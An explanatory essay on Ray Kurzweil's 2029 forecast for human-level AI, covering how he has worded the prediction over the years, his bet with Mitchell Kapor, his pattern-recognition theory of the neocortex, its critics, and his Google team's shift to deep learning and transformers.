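# Ray Kurzweil's path to human-level AI: from reverse-engineering the brain to scaling deep learning

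## What Kurzweil predicted for 2029

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. He studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and became known for his work in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that finds letters, words and other regularities in noisy data. His inventions include a machine that reads print aloud for blind people, early speech recognition systems and a music synthesizer. His title at Google is Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. His books on the future of computing include *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

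Kurzweil has forecast since 1999 that machines will reach the human level by 2029. His account of how they will get there has changed. In 2012 he expected engineers to work out the methods of the neocortex, the thin outer layer of the brain where he locates thinking, and to rebuild them in software. By 2024 he gave the credit to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Did the date stay fixed while the route to it changed? That depends partly on what the date is a date of, and his statements differ on this. (He expects the Singularity, a merger of human minds with AI that multiplies our intelligence millions of times, around 2045.)

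### The wording from 1999 to 2026

Kurzweil's forecast refers repeatedly to the Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges question a machine and some humans by text, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil uses AGI to mean a machine that can do anything a human mind can, although he has recently required more than that.

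In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls predicting in 1999 that a Turing test "would be passed by 2029", and adds that he repeated the prediction in 2005. By that account, both early forecasts gave a date only for the Turing test. His spoken recollections are looser. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said he had predicted in 1999 that by 2029 "we'd reach the Turing test and also AGI". In a podcast conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he left out the Turing test: "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." The book's version is probably the most reliable, because it is the most careful of the three and agrees with the rules of a 2002 bet, in which Kurzweil maintains that a computer "will pass the Turing test by 2029".

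Kurzweil's 2012 wording is broader. In a self-interview he published to accompany *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that he had consistently expected AIs to equal people by 2029 "in all of the ways in which humans are now superior", which covers every ability, not just conversation. He discussed the Turing test separately, agreeing that no computer had passed a valid one but adding that it was not 2029 yet. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he again tied the date to the test alone, describing 2029 as the year "when computers will pass the Turing test". In the main text of the 2024 book, he also ties the date to the Turing test, and he calls GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading language models of the time, encouraging steps towards general intelligence.

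Since then he has mostly given dates for AGI. "Artificial general intelligence will be here by 2029," he told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025, according to the transcript in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*. In an interview later that year, transcribed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that AGI mattered more than the Turing test but was "actually the same prediction". He also defined it more demandingly than before, as a machine that can do "what an expert in every field can do all at the same time". (The automatic transcript gives the date as "by 2020", an obvious error; TWiT's own write-up, *Beyond AGI*, gives 2029.) On Diamandis's podcast in January 2026 he apparently made the definition stricter still. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, which paraphrases the conversation, reports that he defined human-level AI as expertise in thousands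 of fields plus the ability to combine insights across them. On this account, passing the Turing test only means matching an ordinary person.

Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, while other forecasts have moved closer to it. He often describes a Stanford conference, held soon after his 1999 book, where the experts agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but estimated, on average, that it would take about a hundred years. His 2024 book cites a 2018 survey of AI experts that gave an aggregate date of around 2060. While he was drafting that book, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it matched his 2029 date exactly, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which, he joked, put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

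Kurzweil does not reject the earlier dates either. When the host of Science Friday asked whether an AI might pass the Turing test before 2029, he mentioned that Elon Musk expected it within two years. He saw no reason to change his own prediction, but added that "it probably will happen sooner than that". In 2025 he told TWiT that 2029 was one of the more conservative predictions. In 1999, "by 2029" was a bold estimate that hardly anyone shared, but it has become an outer limit because he now thinks the event will probably come earlier.

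### Three events under one date

Kurzweil has predicted three events for 2029: AI passing a strict Turing test, AI matching humans in every ability, and AGI. He often treats them as one event, though they could happen at different times.

A Turing test covers anything a judge can draw out in a typed conversation, such as a poem, a proof or advice on a quarrel with a neighbour. Kurzweil takes a pass to mean that the machine has mastered language and common sense as humans possess them. The 2012 forecast of a match in every ability also includes skills that a typed conversation can't show, such as driving a car through traffic. How hard that is to satisfy depends on which humans the machine must match. If the standard is a capable adult, the 2012 forecast is only moderately harder to satisfy than the Turing test. If the machine must match the best surgeon and the best mathematician, the forecast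 comes close to the AGI of the 2025 interview, which no human could equal because nobody is an expert in every field.

Kurzweil gives a reason for treating the events as one. Machines already surpass people in speed and memory, and they master some skills long before others, so they will pass the Turing test only when the last human advantages in language and common sense are gone. By then, he argues in the 2024 book, the machine will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. It will even have to hide this during the test, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it is a machine.

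This seems right in that a machine that passes the Turing test will very likely be superhuman at many things. But passing does not show that the machine is an expert in *all* fields, because the judges cannot hold it to a higher standard than the people it competes against, who are not experts in all fields. A machine could also do the work of every kind of expert and still fail the test by sounding like a machine. Kurzweil told TWiT that AI could not quite keep up a consistent personality yet.

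In the same interview, Kurzweil said he had expected a period of about five years in which some people would claim that machines were passing the Turing test and others would not believe it, until by the end everybody did. He thought that period had already begun and would end in 2029. The date therefore marks general agreement that machines have passed the test, which could come years after they first do so. He made a similar remark to Diamandis about AGI, saying that many things would remind us of it but people would not be convinced in 2026. A forecast about what everyone will accept is hard to score, since a few stubborn doubters could leave it unresolved indefinitely.

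### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One version of the forecast has set rules for judging whether it came true. *A Wager on the Turing Test*, published on Kurzweil's website in April 2002, gives the rules of a bet between him and Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. The host of the TWiT interview put the stake at $20,000.

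Turing left most of the practical details open, including how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges should be, so the rules specify them. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third member whom the other two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who take the test alongside the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer all try to come across as human, and may invent life stories.

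The computer then has to meet two conditions. First, each judge labels each candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils. Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 2, for a median of 2, and the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1. The computer ties with one foil and beats another, so it meets the second condition.

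That second requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Two of the four candidates always meet it, and more can if there are ties. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it more than half the time, but far from always, and a real person in the computer's place would do no better. The rules provide for at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must win. The committee would have to settle that, and its decision could matter a good deal.

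Kurzweil calls these rules much more difficult than other interpretations of the test. They are at least more precise than his statements in the interviews, none of which specifies who judges, for how long, or what counts as success. A chatbot that fooled people in a few minutes of casual talk would not settle the bet.

The rules of the bet define a "Human" as a person without machine or genetic enhancement beyond the level of 2001, so neither side can use implants to win. They define a "Computer" as any nonbiological intelligence, built with any technology, which may contain emulations of biological neurons but not the neurons themselves. Kurzweil could therefore win with a faithful software copy of the neocortex or with a program that works nothing like a brain, so from 2002 onwards at least one version of his forecast did not depend on how the AI was built.

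### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence in the date comes from a trend in the cost of computing. He tracks price-performance, the amount of computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In his "law of accelerating returns", he claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps engineers design the next. With exponential improvement, the doubling time stays roughly constant, and each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

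The law is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the transistors on a chip keep shrinking. Kurzweil's graph of price-performance starts in 1939 with a machine built from relays, and runs through vacuum tubes and single transistors to the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes. He infers that the trend will continue after integrated circuits too. The graph shows a regular trend, but it cannot show that feedback between generations of technology causes it, or that the next technology will arrive on time.

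Kurzweil's recent figures on computing power are fairly consistent. In the 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in the 18 to 19 years between the two books, or one every 16 to 17 months, close to his own figure of about sixteen. His remark on Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money does not fit, because yearly doubling over 18 years would have produced a factor of about 262,000.

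Growth over the longer record is a little slower. Kurzweil told TWiT that price-performance had risen from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion, which he called a 75-quadrillionfold increase. The increase works out to about 71 quadrillionfold, close to his figure, or some 56 doublings at a rate of one every 18 months. In 2024 he had quoted the same 75 quadrillion with an endpoint of only 135 billion calculations, which yields about 19 quadrillion. One of those numbers was wrong, but the error amounts to only two doublings out of 56, which barely changes the long-term trend.

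All of this concerns hardware. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had reached 2029 by reading off his graph when computers would have the speed he thought human performance required. A fast computer also needs the right software, and he has long claimed that software improves exponentially too. His favourite evidence in the 2012 self-interview was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-millionfold gain, faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The algorithms therefore doubled in efficiency about once a year, while the processors doubled in speed every 18 months. This is a striking example, but it is only one, and the engineers already knew exactly what problem they were solving. Nobody in 2012 had a comparable specification for human thought, and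 Kurzweil proposed to get one from the brain.

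## The 2012 route: rebuilding the neocortex in software

In the introduction to *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil admits that nobody fully understood the mechanism of the neocortex, but he argues that engineers knew enough about its functions to design software algorithms that serve the same purpose. He compares this with aviation, where engineers built an industry on the lift of a wing even though scientists had not fully settled the mathematics of it.

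### The pattern recognition theory of mind

Kurzweil calls his account of the brain's method the pattern recognition theory of mind. Its main claim is that the neocortex consists of one small circuit, repeated over and over. In an interview that O'Keefe (2013) published as *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he put the circuit at roughly 100 neurons and the number of copies at about 300 million, all running the same algorithm. Each copy is a pattern recognizer, which learns to detect one pattern. (These figures imply 30 billion neurons. Anatomists have counted only about 16 billion in the human cerebral cortex, so the recognizers are probably fewer or smaller than he thought, but the theory does not depend on the exact number.)

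The recognizers sit side by side in a thin sheet. The connections between them create the hierarchy, because the output of one serves as an input to another. Newborns do not have this hierarchy. According to a Fourmilab review of the book, the genome seems to lay down the wiring inside each recognizer, and training then adjusts the strengths of the connections. Experience also determines which recognizers link up. In *Future of Intelligence*, a lecture to an MIT class about five years after he joined Google, Kurzweil said that the possible links exist from birth, like the streets and avenues of Manhattan, and that learning activates some of them.

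Suppose you are reading the word APPLE. At the bottom of the hierarchy, one recognizer responds to the crossbar of the A and others respond to the two slanted strokes. Each sends a probability upward rather than a yes or no, since the print may be faint. A recognizer for the letter A combines these signals, giving some more weight than others. The crossbar matters a lot because without it the shape is an upside-down V. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, the A recognizer fires and signals the recognizers for words that contain an A, including APPLE.

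Signals also travel downward. Once A, P, P and L have come in, the APPLE recognizer has most of its evidence, so it sends a signal that lowers the threshold of the recognizer for E. That recognizer can then identify an E from a smudge that would normally be illegible. The philosopher Colin McGinn uses much the same example to explain the theory in his review of the book; Berfrois' *Mind Out* excerpts the review.

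At the level above words, a recognizer for apples in general could take inputs from the written word, the spoken word and the sight of the fruit, and pass its output to recognizers for more abstract patterns. In his self-interview for *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil assigns irony, beauty and humour to high-level recognizers. On this theory, getting a joke is the same kind of process as seeing a crossbar, but it involves many more levels of recognizers.

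Kurzweil also uses the hierarchy to explain why humans differ so much from other primates. He told the MIT class that the growth of the frontal cortex gave our ancestors perhaps 20% more neocortex but two or three times as many levels, since each level needs fewer modules than the one below it. Language, art and music followed. He expected another leap once people could add billions of artificial recognizers.

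### The evidence from brains

Kurzweil's simplest evidence is that people can easily recite the alphabet from A to Z but can't recite it backwards unless they have learned the reverse order as a new sequence. He infers that the brain stores patterns as forward sequences made of shorter sequences. The observation is sound, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because any system that had learned to predict the next letter would have the same trouble, whether or not it contained modules of 100 neurons.

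He puts more weight on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who examined many regions of the neocortex in autopsies and found the same repeating pattern and interconnections in all of them. This challenged the common view that regions with different jobs, such as vision and language, must work on different principles. But similar anatomy does not prove that the regions run the same algorithm, just as two identical chips can run different programs. The similarity also has limits, since anatomists have long told dozens of cortical areas apart by differences in their layers.

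The best evidence that the cortex has some general-purpose way of learning comes from people born blind. A region called V1 detects basic visual features such as edges and shading in sighted people, but processes high-level language concepts in people born blind. This is hard to explain if V1 is built only for vision, though it doesn't show how the cortex learns. Kurzweil adds that people who lose the ability to recognize faces after a stroke will relearn it with another region, but the loss is often permanent.

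Kurzweil told the MIT class that a European brain project had identified the 100-neuron module. But Prospect's review, *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013), described the module as speculation that built on the work of the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

### Hidden Markov models

Kurzweil already had a candidate for the brain's algorithm. In the 1980s and 1990s he had built speech recognition systems with hidden Markov models, and in the self-interview he wrote that the mathematics of the neocortex was "very similar" to a hierarchical version of these models he had helped pioneer.

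A hidden Markov model treats data as the noisy output of a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly. In speech, the hidden states are the sounds of the word, and the data are short slices of the recording. Transition probabilities give the chance that the speaker moves from one state to another or stays in the same state for another slice. Emission probabilities give the chance that a state produces a particular observation. The Markov assumption is a simplification in which the next state depends only on the current one.

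Suppose the software has to decide whether someone said "ship" or "sheep". The consonants fit both words equally well, so only the vowel matters. It lasts three slices, which sound like "i", "ee" and "ee". Assume that after each slice, the short vowel of "ship" has a 0.2 chance of continuing and a 0.8 chance of ending. For the long vowel of "sheep", the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. Each slice of the short vowel sounds like "i" with probability 0.6 and like "ee" with probability 0.4. For the long vowel, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

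| | "ship" | "sheep" |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions: continue, continue, end | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| Emissions: "i", "ee", "ee" | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| Product | 0.0031 | 0.0212 |

The product for "sheep" is about seven times as large, so the model picks "sheep", mostly because the vowel lasted so long. Kurzweil told the MIT class that Markov models suited speech because they can learn local variations such as a stretched vowel. A real system also has to learn its probabilities from recordings, and it is not told in advance where each sound starts and stops, so it compares many possible paths through the states.

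Kurzweil said that Markov models do not learn long-distance relationships, so he relied on the hierarchy to capture them. In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state at one level can be an entire model at the level below. For example, a sentence model moves from word to word, and each word is a model that moves from sound to sound. Suppose a sentence begins "The captain boarded the", so the sentence level gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 and "sheep" 0.05. Multiplying these by the products in the table yields 0.0029 for "ship" and 0.0011 for "sheep". As with the smudged E, context changes the result, making "ship" almost three times as likely as "sheep" although the sound alone favoured "sheep".

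Training sets the probabilities but not other settings, such as the maximum number of levels or the height of a threshold. Kurzweil wanted genetic algorithms to tune these, as they had in his speech recognition work. A genetic algorithm creates many versions of a system, tests them, keeps the best, and mixes and randomly alters their settings to make the next generation. The designers would also have to decide how many copies of each pattern to store. Kurzweil (2013) explains in *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from the book, that extra copies help a system recognize different forms of the same pattern, but too many copies of common patterns would waste memory.

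Kurzweil had used these Markov models commercially for years before he argued that the brain works in much the same way, which is a reason for caution about his theory. McGinn remarks that the theory echoes Kurzweil's professional achievements. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert accused Kurzweil of confusing analogues with homologues. In Herbert's view, computers and brains may both recognize patterns, but they do it differently. None of Kurzweil's evidence rules this out. His team at Google later replaced the Markov models with neural networks while keeping the hierarchy, so he was not committed to those particular models.

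### What AI still lacked in 2012

In the self-interview, Kurzweil gives three reasons why AI programs did not yet match human performance. First, he estimates that only the most powerful supercomputers were fast enough, and AI researchers generally did not use them. Second, most hierarchical hidden Markov models had relatively fixed connections, whereas the brain builds its own hierarchy. Third, even a perfect copy of the neocortex, with all 300 million recognizers, would do nothing useful until somebody taught it. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* describes a television interview in which he suggested that such a machine might be cute but would behave like a newborn.

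Kurzweil expected computing trends to provide the necessary hardware. He also had a fairly detailed plan for training the system. A hierarchical system can learn only one or two levels at a time, so he would start with networks that engineers had already trained to recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, drawing on the billions of pages on the web, and gain a new conceptual level with each reading. It would learn much faster than a child. Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had read 200 million pages within weeks. Once one digital neocortex had learned a skill, it could share that skill with all the others.

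The hierarchy seems to be the weakest point of the 2012 plan. Years after the book, Kurzweil told the MIT class that nobody fully understood how the neocortex creates its hierarchy or determines which modules to connect. The software lacked a method for doing this, and engineers could not copy one from the brain because nobody had found it there. All three items were still there when Kurzweil (2022) republished the self-interview as *A conversation on creating a mind*. This is probably weak evidence of his views in 2022, since he also left in a description of a 2012 machine as "the fastest super-computer today".

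### Objections from Marcus, McGinn and Allen

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed the book in *The New Yorker* in November 2012 and thought that only the theory's name was new. The theory reminded him of the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more of Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which the inventor Jeff Hawkins had been promoting. Marcus wanted a working computer model as proof and pointed out that programmers had already tried many similar designs, often with poor results. In the book, Kurzweil acknowledges that his approach resembles Hawkins's but claims that hierarchical hidden Markov models are better at detecting patterns.

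The lack of a working model matters more to the forecast than the lack of originality, because an old idea can still work. Kurzweil's methods could transcribe speech, but nobody had shown that they could produce anything like general thought. In *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, du Castel (2015) built a prototype of an extended theory that covers movement as well as perception, but he ended by proposing ways to validate it. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, mocked Kurzweil's plan as building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn, which is a fair description of how engineers later built large language models.

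McGinn's main objection was that pattern recognition belongs to perception, and that most of the mind consists of other things, such as emotion, imagination, reasoning, intention and pain. Kurzweil's theory offers an explanation for some of these. He argues that remembering uses the same patterns as perceiving, and that a pattern from one field can provide an insight in another. In his example, the molecules of a gas move at random, yet almost all of them eventually leave an open beaker. He suggests that evolution can similarly move towards greater intelligence even though individual changes have no direction.

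But Kurzweil wanted to supplement the recognizers' reasoning with a module that searches for contradictions between ideas, which he says human brains lack, and another that looks for open questions in every discipline. He also wanted a way to step through several lists at once, as "the equivalent of structured thought". He says that people can handle about four lists at a time, so the human brain must have some such ability too. It is not obvious how pattern recognition would provide it, which gives McGinn's objection some force.

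McGinn also complained that Kurzweil describes neurons as if they were little people. Herbert, though also a critic of Kurzweil, disagreed and insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognize and read. McGinn replied that neurons only enable a person to think, as wings enable a bird to fly. This dispute has little bearing on the 2029 forecast, because the judges in a Turing test see only what the machine types.

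In October 2011, a year before the book came out, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's timetable in an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They disputed his 2045 date, but their argument applies even more strongly to his earlier date of 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software for human-level AI must come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all of these unlikely by 2045. A large part of the reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the brain's structure is "getting harder" to understand "as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

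Kurzweil (2011) replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He gives a fuller answer in the introduction to the 2012 book, where he distinguishes true complexity of design from apparent complexity. A forest seems hopelessly complicated when described branch by branch. The Mandelbrot set, a mathematical image with endless detail, comes from a formula of six characters. The brain could likewise repeat a fairly simple design hundreds of millions of times. Kurzweil also points to the genome, which has to contain that design and which, by his estimate, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

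The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this use of the genome in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers argued that development adds information at every step, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the brain. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor doesn't show how little information it takes to create Microsoft Word. Kurzweil can reply that he needs only the brain's learning method, not everything it has learned. Even so, a short recipe may be very hard to find, just as someone who had only the picture of the Mandelbrot set could spend years looking for the six-character formula that generates it.

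Allen also called systems like Watson brittle: they could not generalize, and often gave nonsensical answers outside their specific areas. Kurzweil replied that much the same was true of humans, and that Watson's areas included all of Wikipedia. The breadth of Watson's knowledge doesn't quite answer Allen's objection, which was about how it failed. In the televised match, for example, Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Kurzweil also reported in his introduction that IBM was preparing Watson to become a master diagnostician, but IBM's health venture disappointed, and the company sold much of it in 2022.

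AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, judged that Allen had not offered enough evidence to settle how fast either field would move. Fifteen years after he wrote, Allen looks right about the brain, since neuroscientists have not found the algorithm of the neocortex. But engineers have come much closer to building an equivalent from scratch than he thought likely.

### What brain mapping has delivered

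Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve exponentially, and brain maps have become far more detailed. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what the cells do with how they connect. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, helped produce the map.

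MICrONS is a good test of the 2012 plan because the US intelligence agency that funded it wanted to reverse-engineer the cortex's algorithms to improve machine learning. The researchers found some rules in the wiring. For example, neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, and inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are selective about their targets. But these rules describe the finished circuit, not how the cortex learns. Markram's Blue Brain Project, which Kurzweil discusses in the book, also fell short of its goal, which was to simulate a complete human brain by 2023.

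As of late 2026, no leading AI system is known to use an algorithm that came from these maps. AI did benefit from older, looser borrowings from the brain. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and the neocognitron, which drew on studies of the visual cortex, was a forerunner of the networks that later learned to recognize images. But the leading systems learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust the strength of each connection, and Kurzweil told the MIT class that the brain does not use it. More recently, AI has mostly helped neuroscience rather than the reverse. The MICrONS team relied on neural networks to trace the neurons through millions of microscope images, which would have taken people far too long by hand.

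## The move to deep learning, 2012 to 2024

While neuroscientists were mapping the cortex, Kurzweil was applying his theory to language at Google. Google co-founder Larry Page had read *How to Create a Mind* and liked it, so Kurzweil asked him to invest in a company he had started a couple of weeks earlier to develop the book's ideas. Page offered to buy the company instead. As Kurzweil told the MIT class, Page argued that Google already had a billion pictures of dogs and cats, plenty of other data, and lots of computers and talent. Deep learning needs all of these. In the autumn of 2012, around the time the book came out, a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

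### Smart Reply

Kurzweil's team, which grew to about 45 people, built a new version of Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests three short answers to an email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original system, which helped to write 10% of the replies sent from phones in Google's Inbox app. It used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The system read the email this way, then went through the possible replies word by word too, which took a lot of computation.

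*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), which Kurzweil co-wrote, adopts the hierarchy of modules from his book *How to Create a Mind*, but each module is a neural network instead of a Markov model. "We can use backpropagation, we might as well use it," Kurzweil told the MIT class.

*Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) describes a system that uses levels of neural networks to choose replies to emails. At the first level, one network takes the body of the email and another takes the subject line. Each represents the words and short phrases in its text as vectors, which are lists of numbers that the system learns to associate with them, and adds these vectors up. Each network learns to pick out good replies using only its own part of the email. At the second level, another network combines their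 outputs into one vector for the whole email. Strope and Kurzweil describe this level as more abstract and as covering a wider timescale, much as Kurzweil had described the higher levels of the neocortex.

The system has a fixed list of replies and a precomputed vector for each. It scores each reply by multiplying the reply's vector by the email's vector, number by number, and adding up the results, then gives common replies a bonus. For example, the bonus changes a suggestion from "It's printed" to "Yes, I did", which people are more likely to click.

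In live tests, people clicked on the final system's suggestions 4% more often than on the LSTM's, and the system produced them in 1% of the time the LSTM took. The hierarchy may account for only part of these gains. An early version reached only 67% of the LSTM's click rate, and the bonus for common replies raised that to 88%. The rate rose to 104% when the team introduced the two-level structure and a better way of sampling the training data at the same time, so the hierarchy's share of that increase is unknown. The speed came mostly from computing the reply vectors in advance and searching them efficiently.

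The system also used only a small part of the 2012 theory. It had two levels, which engineers had laid out by hand, and the higher level sent no signals to lower thresholds in the level below. Like the AI programs Kurzweil had criticized in 2012, it could not build its own hierarchy.

In a late 2017 interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil said that Smart Reply had to understand the meaning of an email. This claim has some merit, since the system could find apt replies that shared no keywords with the email. But choosing from a list of replies is much more limited than the open conversation of a Turing test.

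### The Universal Sentence Encoder

The team's next system used a transformer, a design that other Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and that now underlies large language models. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents two programs that turn any English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Kurzweil is the last of the paper's 13 authors. The simpler program averages the vectors of the words and short phrases and passes the result through an ordinary neural network. The other uses a transformer, which has six layers according to *Measuring a Texts Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (2021).

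Most of the training text was unlabelled and came from Wikipedia, news sites and discussion forums. The team added a smaller set of human-labelled sentence pairs. Other programs could then use the vectors for new tasks, such as judging whether a phrase from a film review was positive or negative. With 1,000 labelled phrases, a program using the transformer's vectors was right 84.9% of the time. A network trained from scratch was right 68% of the time with the same 1,000 phrases, and reached 84.9% only with all 67,349.

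Within a year of the Smart Reply paper, Kurzweil had co-authored a paper with Cer and colleagues on a system that drew little on his theory of the brain. They do not mention the neocortex, and their transformer is a single network, not a hierarchy of modules.

### The objections of 2018

Kurzweil gave his MIT lecture in early 2018, a few weeks before that paper appeared. He already credited the recent excitement in AI to many-layered networks and cheap computing, the two causes he would also emphasize in 2024. But he did not think deep learning was enough, and he gave several reasons.

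Kurzweil noted that the brain does not use backpropagation. He also quoted a motto in the field, "life begins at a billion examples", whereas a person can learn something from a boss or a spouse who says it once or twice. Programmers could sometimes generate the data they lacked. The rules of Go fit on one page, so a program can play itself indefinitely, and he thought the same applied to mathematics. Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 3.5 million real miles, enough to build a simulator in which they drove a billion more. Language was harder because nobody had labelled Google's billions of sentences with their meanings, and the labels would themselves have to be in language, which the machine could not yet understand.

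Kurzweil also complained that a deep network is a black box and lacks the hierarchy found in the world and in the brain. He wanted a hierarchy of modules instead of "one big massive neural net" because he believed it would need fewer examples and be easier to explain, since engineers could inspect each module.

His own team's work had already weakened some of these objections. Smart Reply learned from about 300 million pairs of emails and replies, and no one had to label them, because the reply a person sent served as the right answer. For each email in a batch of 50, the network learned to score the true reply above the other 49. Large language models extend this method to all text.

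### How language models learn

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or more strictly the next token, which is often a fragment of a word. Given the first four words of "The captain boarded the ship," the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The fifth word is the label, which the writer of the sentence has already supplied. The model's error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. If it gave "ship" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, and if it gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the loss. To predict well across billions of sentences, the model has to pick up grammar, facts about ships and a good deal of common sense. Training this way avoids Kurzweil's chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody has to write down what a sentence means.

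The transformer's main innovation is how it uses context. Each word starts as a vector that includes information about its position. In every layer, the model computes three new vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would help interpret the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can provide about others, and the value contains the information that is passed on. The model compares one word with the others by taking the dot product of its query with each of their keys. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in each vector to keep them in a workable range, then converts them into weights that add up to 1.

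A model processing "it" in "The captain boarded the ship, but it sank" might score "ship" 2 and both "captain" and "it" 0, ignoring the other words for simplicity. The model raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, giving 7.4, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 9.4. "Ship" therefore gets about 79% of the weight and the other two words get about 11% each. The model adds up the three words' value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the vector for "it", which now carries information about a ship. A small neural network processes each word's vector further, and the next layer repeats the procedure with different weights.

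A transformer can connect a word directly to any earlier word, even in its first layer. Kurzweil had relied on his hierarchy for such long-distance connections, so transformers removed one of the main engineering reasons for using the hierarchy.

A transformer compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. Cer and colleagues found that their transformer slowed down noticeably on long sentences, while the averaging program hardly did.

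### Which objections survive

Kurzweil's remark that the brain does not learn by backpropagation is probably still right, although some neuroscientists think it may do something roughly equivalent. The remark is no longer much of an objection to deep learning, because networks trained by backpropagation can hold conversations and write software.

The objection about labels mostly no longer applies. Companies still pay people to rate a model's answers, but only after the model has learned language from unlabelled text. They also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, much as Kurzweil suggested when he compared mathematics with Go.

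Deep learning still needs billions of examples to learn a language from scratch, far more than a brain does. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Once trained, though, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message, or from instructions alone. The Universal Sentence Encoder's success with 1,000 film-review phrases was an early, modest version of the same effect.

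Kurzweil seems to have been wrong that AI needed a hierarchy of separate modules. Many leading models contain sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them, but the experts are arranged in parallel, not in a hierarchy, and are used mainly to save computation. He could fairly reply that a transformer's layers form a kind of hierarchy, since later layers build on the results of earlier ones. But engineers get that hierarchy simply by stacking layers within one large neural net.

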